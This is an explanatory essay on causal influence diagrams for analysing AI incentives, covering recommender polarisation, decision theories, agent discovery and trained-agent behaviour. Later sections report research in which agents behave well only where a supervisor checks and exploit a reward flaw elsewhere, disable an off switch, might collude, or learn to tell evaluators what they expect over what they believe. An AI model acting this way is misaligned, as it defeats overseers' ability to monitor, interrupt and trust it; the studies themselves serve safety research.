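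Of course, the predictor has no such power. Carey and colleagues make the same complaint here as they did about the pilot: a chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even when it can do nothing to bring that about. They therefore defined what they called a control incentive, now known as an instrumental control incentive. A variable has one if the agent's decision affects its utility by way of that variable. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be some set of observations, pa, and some alternative decision, d, such that:

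E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

The right side is the utility the agent expects from its policy. The left side is the same expectation, except that X takes the value it would have had under d while everything else follows the agent's actual decision. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one affecting X and the other affecting the rest of the world, and asking whether the first copy matters to the agent.

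The test for an instrumental control incentive on a variable X is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Carey and colleagues apply it to a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. Attendance has this incentive because the decision affects it and it affects results. Student illness also affects results, but it doesn't have the incentive because the decision doesn't affect it.

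### A recommender that polarises its readers

The best-known application is to a program that chooses posts for a social media user and is rewarded for clicks. The post affects the user's opinions, and both the post and the opinions affect the clicks:

Post → Opinion → Clicks, and also Post → Clicks

The numbers below are invented. The program can show a reader either a political or an apolitical post, and the reader ends up either polarised or moderate.

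| | Political post | Apolitical post |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the reader is polarised | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Click rate if polarised | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Click rate if moderate | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected clicks | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Expected clicks with polarisation held at 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The political post gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 expected clicks and the apolitical one gets 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the optimal policy is to show the political post. Now suppose the program shows the political post but the reader's opinion stays as the apolitical post would have left it. Expected clicks fall to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. Because this differs from 0.80, opinion has an instrumental control incentive. It is also below 0.54, so the political post is optimal only because it polarises people.

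The designer can't stop posts from affecting opinions but can change the reward. In the last row, the program is rewarded for the clicks it would get if readers were polarised with probability 0.2 whatever it showed them. The apolitical post now scores higher, at 0.54 against 0.50. No path leads from the reader's actual opinion to the reward, so the instrumental control incentive is gone. Carey calls this a path-specific objective, because the program is scored as if one of the paths by which it affects clicks didn't exist.

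The designer still has to estimate the clicks of readers whose opinions the program has not influenced. Carey and colleagues suggest training a prediction model on users who have each seen only one post. They also warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another. For example, if political posts also make readers angry, and angry readers both click more and become polarised, then the program still has an incentive to anger people even when the reward holds opinion fixed. The post *Counterfactual control incentives* gives a counterexample to the 2020 proposal. The problem arises when the variables between the decision and the clicks carry information about one another, so that the designer cannot hold just one of them fixed.

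### Influence as a side effect

Even without proxies, a program with no incentive to change opinions can still change them. Suppose moderate readers clicked on political posts at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.4. With polarisation held at 0.2, the political post would score 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 and beat the apolitical one. The program would then show the political post and polarise 80% of readers, even though polarising them would not raise the post's score.

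Carey introduces the impact incentive to cover such cases. A variable has one if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. The variable and some utility must both be downstream of the decision, but the variable need not lie on a path from the decision to the utility. In the altered example, opinion has an impact incentive relative to a baseline of always showing the apolitical post.

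A designer who wants to prevent side effects can penalize the program for moving opinions away from the baseline. For example, the penalty might be λ times the probability that the reader's opinion differs from what it would have been after an apolitical post. The political post leads by 0.80 to 0.54 under the original reward, so a penalty above 0.26 reverses the choice.

How large λ must be depends on how many readers would be polarised by both posts. No experiment can directly reveal this, because no one can see how the same reader would have reacted to each post. The political post polarises 80% of readers and the apolitical post 20%. If the 20% all belong to the 80%, the posts lead to different opinions in 60% of readers, and λ must exceed about 0.43. If instead each post polarises exactly those whom the other leaves moderate, the opinions differ in every reader, and λ need only exceed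 0.26. Choosing between these possibilities requires a structural model, whose assumptions may be wrong. Carey suggests avoiding the problem by penalising the difference between the two overall rates of polarisation, which a trial can measure.

The penalty gives the program an instrumental control incentive on opinion again, because the program now does better if it keeps opinions near the baseline. That incentive may be useful if outside groups are using the platform to spread extremism, since a designer may then prefer a program that actively works against them. If the worry is manipulation by the program itself, a path-specific objective removes the incentive and leaves people free to change their minds for other reasons.

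Whether a change counts as a side effect or an instrument can also depend on how one draws the diagram. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward each act will bring and picks the act with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the future state of its environment lies on the path to the reward and has an instrumental control incentive. If the diagram treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the future state is off the path, because the estimate depends on the present state and the act. Any change to the future state then counts as a side effect. The machine is the same in both cases, and its influence may be just as finely tuned to getting reward, so the second diagram alone gives a designer no reason for reassurance.

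Similar care is necessary when a system makes more than one decision. In another of Carey's examples, an agent sets two dials in turn, and a lock opens only if both show 9. The second decision has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second dial if the first dial is at 9, but not if it is at 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the agent does next. An incentive may therefore be present under every policy for the other decisions, or only under some. The single-decision tests can still rule out incentives. If the graph permits no incentive when we treat all the other decisions as chance nodes, no policy for those decisions can create one.

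### The limits of the tests

Proofs show that the tests for each of the four concepts, and for impact incentives, are as good as tests using only the graph can be. If a variable fails the test, no choice of probabilities or functions could give it the incentive. If it passes, at least one choice would. A pass therefore shows that the structure permits the incentive, but not that a particular system has it. Suppose both posts in the recommender example polarised 20% of readers. Someone who knew only that posts may affect opinions would draw the same diagram, and the test would still flag opinion, although the program could gain nothing through its effect on opinion.

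Researchers do not know how often a permitted incentive is actually present. Meek proved in 1995 that d-connected variables are correlated in almost all models with a given graph. Carey thinks a similar argument might work for incentives, but nobody has supplied one yet. Such an argument would not show how strong the incentives are, because the recommender's diagram would have the same arrows whether polarising readers added 0.30 or 0.003 to the expected clicks.

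The tests also require knowledge of the graph's structure. Designers often know much of it, because many of the arrows follow from their choices about what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. They may know much less about the people and institutions the system will affect, and if they omit an arrow, they can miss an incentive. Carey notes that plenty of experimental data can also make the tests unnecessary, because one could then measure unfairness directly. Some situations do not fit a fixed graph, because earlier events determine which variables exist.

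If a rival agent can observe a system's policy and adapt to it, the policy affects the rival's behaviour by a route that may not appear in the diagram. An incentive that the single-agent test rules out could then still arise.

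## What the diagrams assume about the agent

The tests for incentives use a diagram of a system's situation to predict what the system will do. The prediction also depends on how the system chooses, and the definition of a causal influence diagram specifies much of this. *Agent Incentives* does not address the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, but its definitions imply that the agent in a standard diagram chooses as causal decision theory recommends.

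### Why the agent in a diagram chooses causally

In the structural version of a diagram, the decision D has no function until someone selects a policy π. Then

D = π(pa, ε)

where pa is what the agent observes and ε is a random input that allows the agent to mix its acts. The definition requires ε to be independent of every other noise term. Any path that leads from the decision back through its causes also passes through something the agent has observed, which blocks it. So for every act d that the policy might select after observing pa:

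E[U | D=d, pa] = E[U | do(D=d), pa]

Evidential decision theorists maximise the left side and causal decision theorists maximise the right. Since the two sides are equal, both theories recommend the same decisions in a standard diagram. The random input serves as Meek and Glymour's intervention variable, because it affects the decision and is independent of whatever the decision does not cause.

Newcomb's problem therefore has no faithful standard diagram. The diagram would need a common cause of the choice and the prediction, such as the agent's disposition. An arrow from the disposition to the decision would mean that the agent observes her disposition, so her choice would give her no further evidence about the prediction, as in Eells's tickle defence. Without the arrow, the choice and the prediction are independent. A predictor that forecasts one box with probability p is then right with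 probability p about an agent whose policy is to take one box, and with probability 1 − p about an agent whose policy is to take both. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.99. An arrow from the decision to the prediction would restore the correlation, but it would also make the choice a cause of the prediction.

Exotic evidence is impossible for a simpler reason, which is that the diagrams may not contain cycles. If an agent has foreseen an effect of her choice, an arrow must run from that effect back to her decision, and this completes a cycle. The diagrams therefore cannot represent Fallen Door, in which a crystal ball shows the agent her broken door before she decides whether to kick it down.

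Uncertainty about causes is easier to represent. Suppose the agent does not know which causal model is correct. We can add the model as a chance node K that she does not observe:

Decision → Outcome ← K, and Outcome → Utility

The expected utility of always choosing d is then

EU(d) = Σ_k P(k | D=d) × Σ_o P(o | d, k) × V(o)

= Σ_k P(k) × Σ_o P(o | do(d), k) × V(o)

The first line follows from the laws of probability. The second line follows because the diagram connects K and the decision only through their common effects, so choosing d is no evidence about K, and because conditioning on d within a model gives the same result as intervening. If P(k) is the agent's credence in each model, the second line is Stern's (2017) formula.

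In Schwarz's example, Jeffrey's formula failed because the agent's intervention was evidence for one hypothesis about the chances. That can't happen in a causal influence diagram, because the decision has no distribution of its own, so the diagram can't represent a hypothesis about how likely the agent is to choose an act. Meek and Glymour wanted a single formula that both causal and evidential decision theorists could accept. The diagrams provide one, but they leave out the cases on which the two groups disagree.

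AI researchers had a practical reason to treat a system's acts as interventions. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) describes a learner that does not know which environment it is in and has a policy for each environment it might be in. The learner updates its beliefs based on what it observes, but treats its own acts as interventions that provide no evidence about the environment. Otherwise, trying the policy suited to one environment would make the learner more confident that it was in that environment.

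Everitt had also studied agents that violate the assumption before turning to influence diagrams. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, which first appeared in 2015, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) consider a hidden state s that influences both the agent's act a and what it perceives next, e. As in Huber's equation, evidential and causal decision theory differ only in their weights. Evidential decision theory weights each hidden state by P(s | a) and causal decision theory by P(s), just as Stern's formula weights each causal model by the agent's prior credence in it. If we delete the arrow from s to a, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the two theories use the same weights. But the arrow may be realistic for an AI system, since a predictor could have read its source code.

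In one of their examples, a parasite makes people fond of cats. Evidential decision theory advises against petting a kitten, because petting it is a sign of infection. In a longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Evidential decision theory then gives different answers depending on what the agent treats as evidence. If it treats only its next act as evidence, it goes to the doctor. If it treats its whole future policy as evidence, it infers that it is probably healthy because it would not pet a kitten, and it stays at home. Causal decision theory gives the same answer either way, because an agent learns nothing from its own future interventions.

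Everitt and colleagues judged a theory by how much utility its followers get. They concluded that neither causal nor evidential decision theory was the final answer, because causal agents do badly in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents do badly in the kitten problem. They also found that what causal decision theory recommends depends on what the modeller includes in the hidden state. If a model of Newcomb's problem records only how much people who take one box or two usually receive, and not whether the box is full, the causal agent takes one box, as the evidential agent does.

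### Adding a node for the policy

Mechanised causal graphs can represent Newcomb's problem. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy (or "decision rule"). Unlike in an influence diagram, the policy is itself a variable with a probability distribution, and other variables can depend on it. In Newcomb's problem, the way the predictor makes its prediction depends on it:

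Decision ← Policy → Prediction mechanism → Prediction

The decision and the prediction both affect the agent's utility. MacDermott and colleagues use this graph to compare evidential and causal decision theory with functional decision theory, a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose how every instance of her decision procedure should behave. The three theories maximise different quantities:

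Evidential: E[U | D=d, pa]

Causal: E[U | do(D=d), pa]

Functional: E[U | do(Policy=π)]

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent conditions on her decision. Her decision is evidence about her policy, and therefore about the prediction, so she takes one box. A causal agent intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the policy to the decision. Her choice is then no evidence about the prediction, so she takes both boxes. A functional agent intervenes on the policy, which affects both the decision and the prediction, so she takes one box.

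Two variants separate the theories further. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put the million in the box only if it predicted that she would take only one box on seeing the money. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with identical source code must each cooperate or defect. MacDermott and colleagues also consider an "updateless" causal theory, which intervenes on the policy and ignores the agent's observations, but uses an ordinary causal graph.

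| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent version, evidential agents also take both boxes, because they can already see whether the million is there. The predictor foresees this, so evidential and causal agents average about $11,000. An agent who could bind herself in advance to take one box on seeing the million would average $990,010. A functional agent gets the same amount without binding herself, because she follows the policy she would have wanted to commit to.

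Meek and Glymour traced the dispute to whether an action is an intervention, but the third row shows that two people can agree that it is and still disagree about what the agent intervenes on. If she intervenes on her decision, she should take both boxes. If she intervenes on her policy, she should take one, even with an ordinary notion of cause. A two-boxer can reply that the predictor has already examined the policy, so changing it now can't change what the predictor saw. That seems right if the intervention happens at the moment of choice, so the one-boxer needs a reason to evaluate policies as if the agent were choosing them earlier. One-boxers usually cite their larger winnings, but two-boxers have never accepted that reason.

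A further difficulty for functional decision theory is that it relies on a kind of causation for which, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, no formal theory exists. To cooperate with her twin, the agent must suppose that changing her own policy would change the twin's. The connection between the policies is logical rather than physical, since both come from the same code. One could estimate the probabilities a causal agent needs by assigning acts at random, and those an evidential agent needs by observing similar agents, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a functional agent would learn what it needs to know.

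These differences matter to designers who rely on the incentive tests. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is not downstream of the decision, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. An evidential agent would still choose one box because that choice is evidence about the prediction. Some safety proposals also depend on AI systems reporting one another's misconduct, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems that reason like the cooperating twins might collude instead.

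### Which systems count as agents

Before drawing a diagram, a designer must decide which parts of a system are decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on mechanised causal graphs. Under this test, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

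The main example is a mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. Its policy thus responds to the mechanisms of both its position and its reward.

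A second experiment distinguishes what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Position therefore has only instrumental value, and the cheese is the utility. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm and prove that it recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most important is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes.

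Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when taken together with its design process. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a system's behaviour, the training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy usually does not because it has stopped learning.

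The test also reveals a problem with rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, which is meant to remove its instrumental control incentive on opinion. Designers commonly train the prediction model on past users, whose opinions earlier recommendations may already have changed. If people reacted to posts differently, the model would make different predictions, and training would produce a different recommender. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the recommender would therefore count as influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. A model that predicted the clicks of uninfluenced users would avoid this, but the diagram is the same for both models.

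Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only when no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. The graph of Newcomb's problem violates this condition too, since the prediction mechanism depends on the policy. In a related case, their algorithm mislabels an agent's decision as a chance event. The decision does not affect the agent's utility, but the agent's policy does, because another agent responds to it. Their proof assumes that agents do not exploit this kind of influence, and they do not settle which learning systems would come to exploit it.

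### Whether trained systems behave as predicted

Even when a designer has drawn the right diagram, a learning algorithm may not find the policy that is optimal in it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied systems whose chosen act can differ from the act that is carried out, for example because a supervisor steps in. They compared four algorithms:

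- Q-learning estimates the value of an act from its reward and the value of the best act available next, even if the supervisor would block that next act.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the next act that its own policy would choose.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next act that is actually carried out.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt proved that the first two algorithms learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever modified their acts, provided they try every act in every state often enough. That policy does not account for the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa does not always settle on a policy. When it does, the policy accounts for future interventions but not for any intervention on the present act.

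In one experiment, the system chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time it was sent to the one it hadn't chosen. Completing the task earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the system entered reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The last column follows from the payoffs.

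| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation so that they could exploit the flaw in reality. A system that always completed the task without exploiting the flaw would have averaged 1.8. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their poor scores, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

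The algorithms divided in the same way in two small grid worlds. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa mostly left an off switch alone, although virtual Sarsa was inconsistent in some runs. They also drank whisky that made their later moves erratic. The other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores modifications to its actions is easier to interrupt, but for the same reason it does not protect itself from damage.

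A diagram that included the supervisor would have predicted that all four algorithms would adapt to supervision, since adapting increased their reward. Langlois and Everitt instead drew a diagram of the problem each algorithm in effect solves. For Q-learning, that problem omits the modifications. The diagrams can therefore describe such systems only after someone has analysed the algorithm. The experiments used tiny environments, so they provide little direct evidence about large neural networks, but they do show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce systems that maximise reward.

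### Why correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

A system can also learn a policy that is optimal throughout its training and still pursue a different goal afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study how developers could train a system to report what it believes, including about things the developers cannot observe. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable.

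Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but neither the system nor its developers observe it directly. The developers can therefore reward an answer about sunshine only for matching their own best guess.

Suppose the developers call any day above 15°C sunny, and this is correct for every report they use in training. Later the system receives a report from a hotter country, describing a day with heavy rain and a temperature of 22°C. An honest system would answer that the sun was probably not shining, while a system that had learned to predict the developers' verdict would answer that it was, even though both would have received full marks in training.

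The proof generalises this example. It compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and giving the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are optimal for both goals under every training condition. If the evaluator would make a mistake under some other condition, the two goals require different answers there. There is an agent that pursues the second goal under every condition and performs optimally throughout training. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may therefore produce that agent instead of an honest one.

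The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Any agent that remains optimal under all changes of conditions must then give the evaluator's answer even when it believes something else. In the environments this theorem covers, such an agent must have learned an accurate causal model of its surroundings, so ignorance does not explain its answer.

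The impossibility theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A training method that might produce any capable agent might obviously produce a dishonest one, and the theorem gives no probability that it will. Real training methods may favour some policies over others that score equally well. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so a tendency towards honesty that the developers did not know about would not let them be certain that the system is honest. They would need grounds for expecting that tendency, or feedback based on something other than the system's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting this feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings.

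The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of those variables. Without these assumptions, even defining honesty would be harder.

A designer can draw only limited conclusions from the absence of an incentive in a diagram. The utility node represents what the developers reward in training, but the trained system may have acquired a different goal that led to the same behaviour there. Even if a diagram correctly shows that the training reward gives a system no reason to deceive anyone, the system could still deceive people under conditions its training did not cover.
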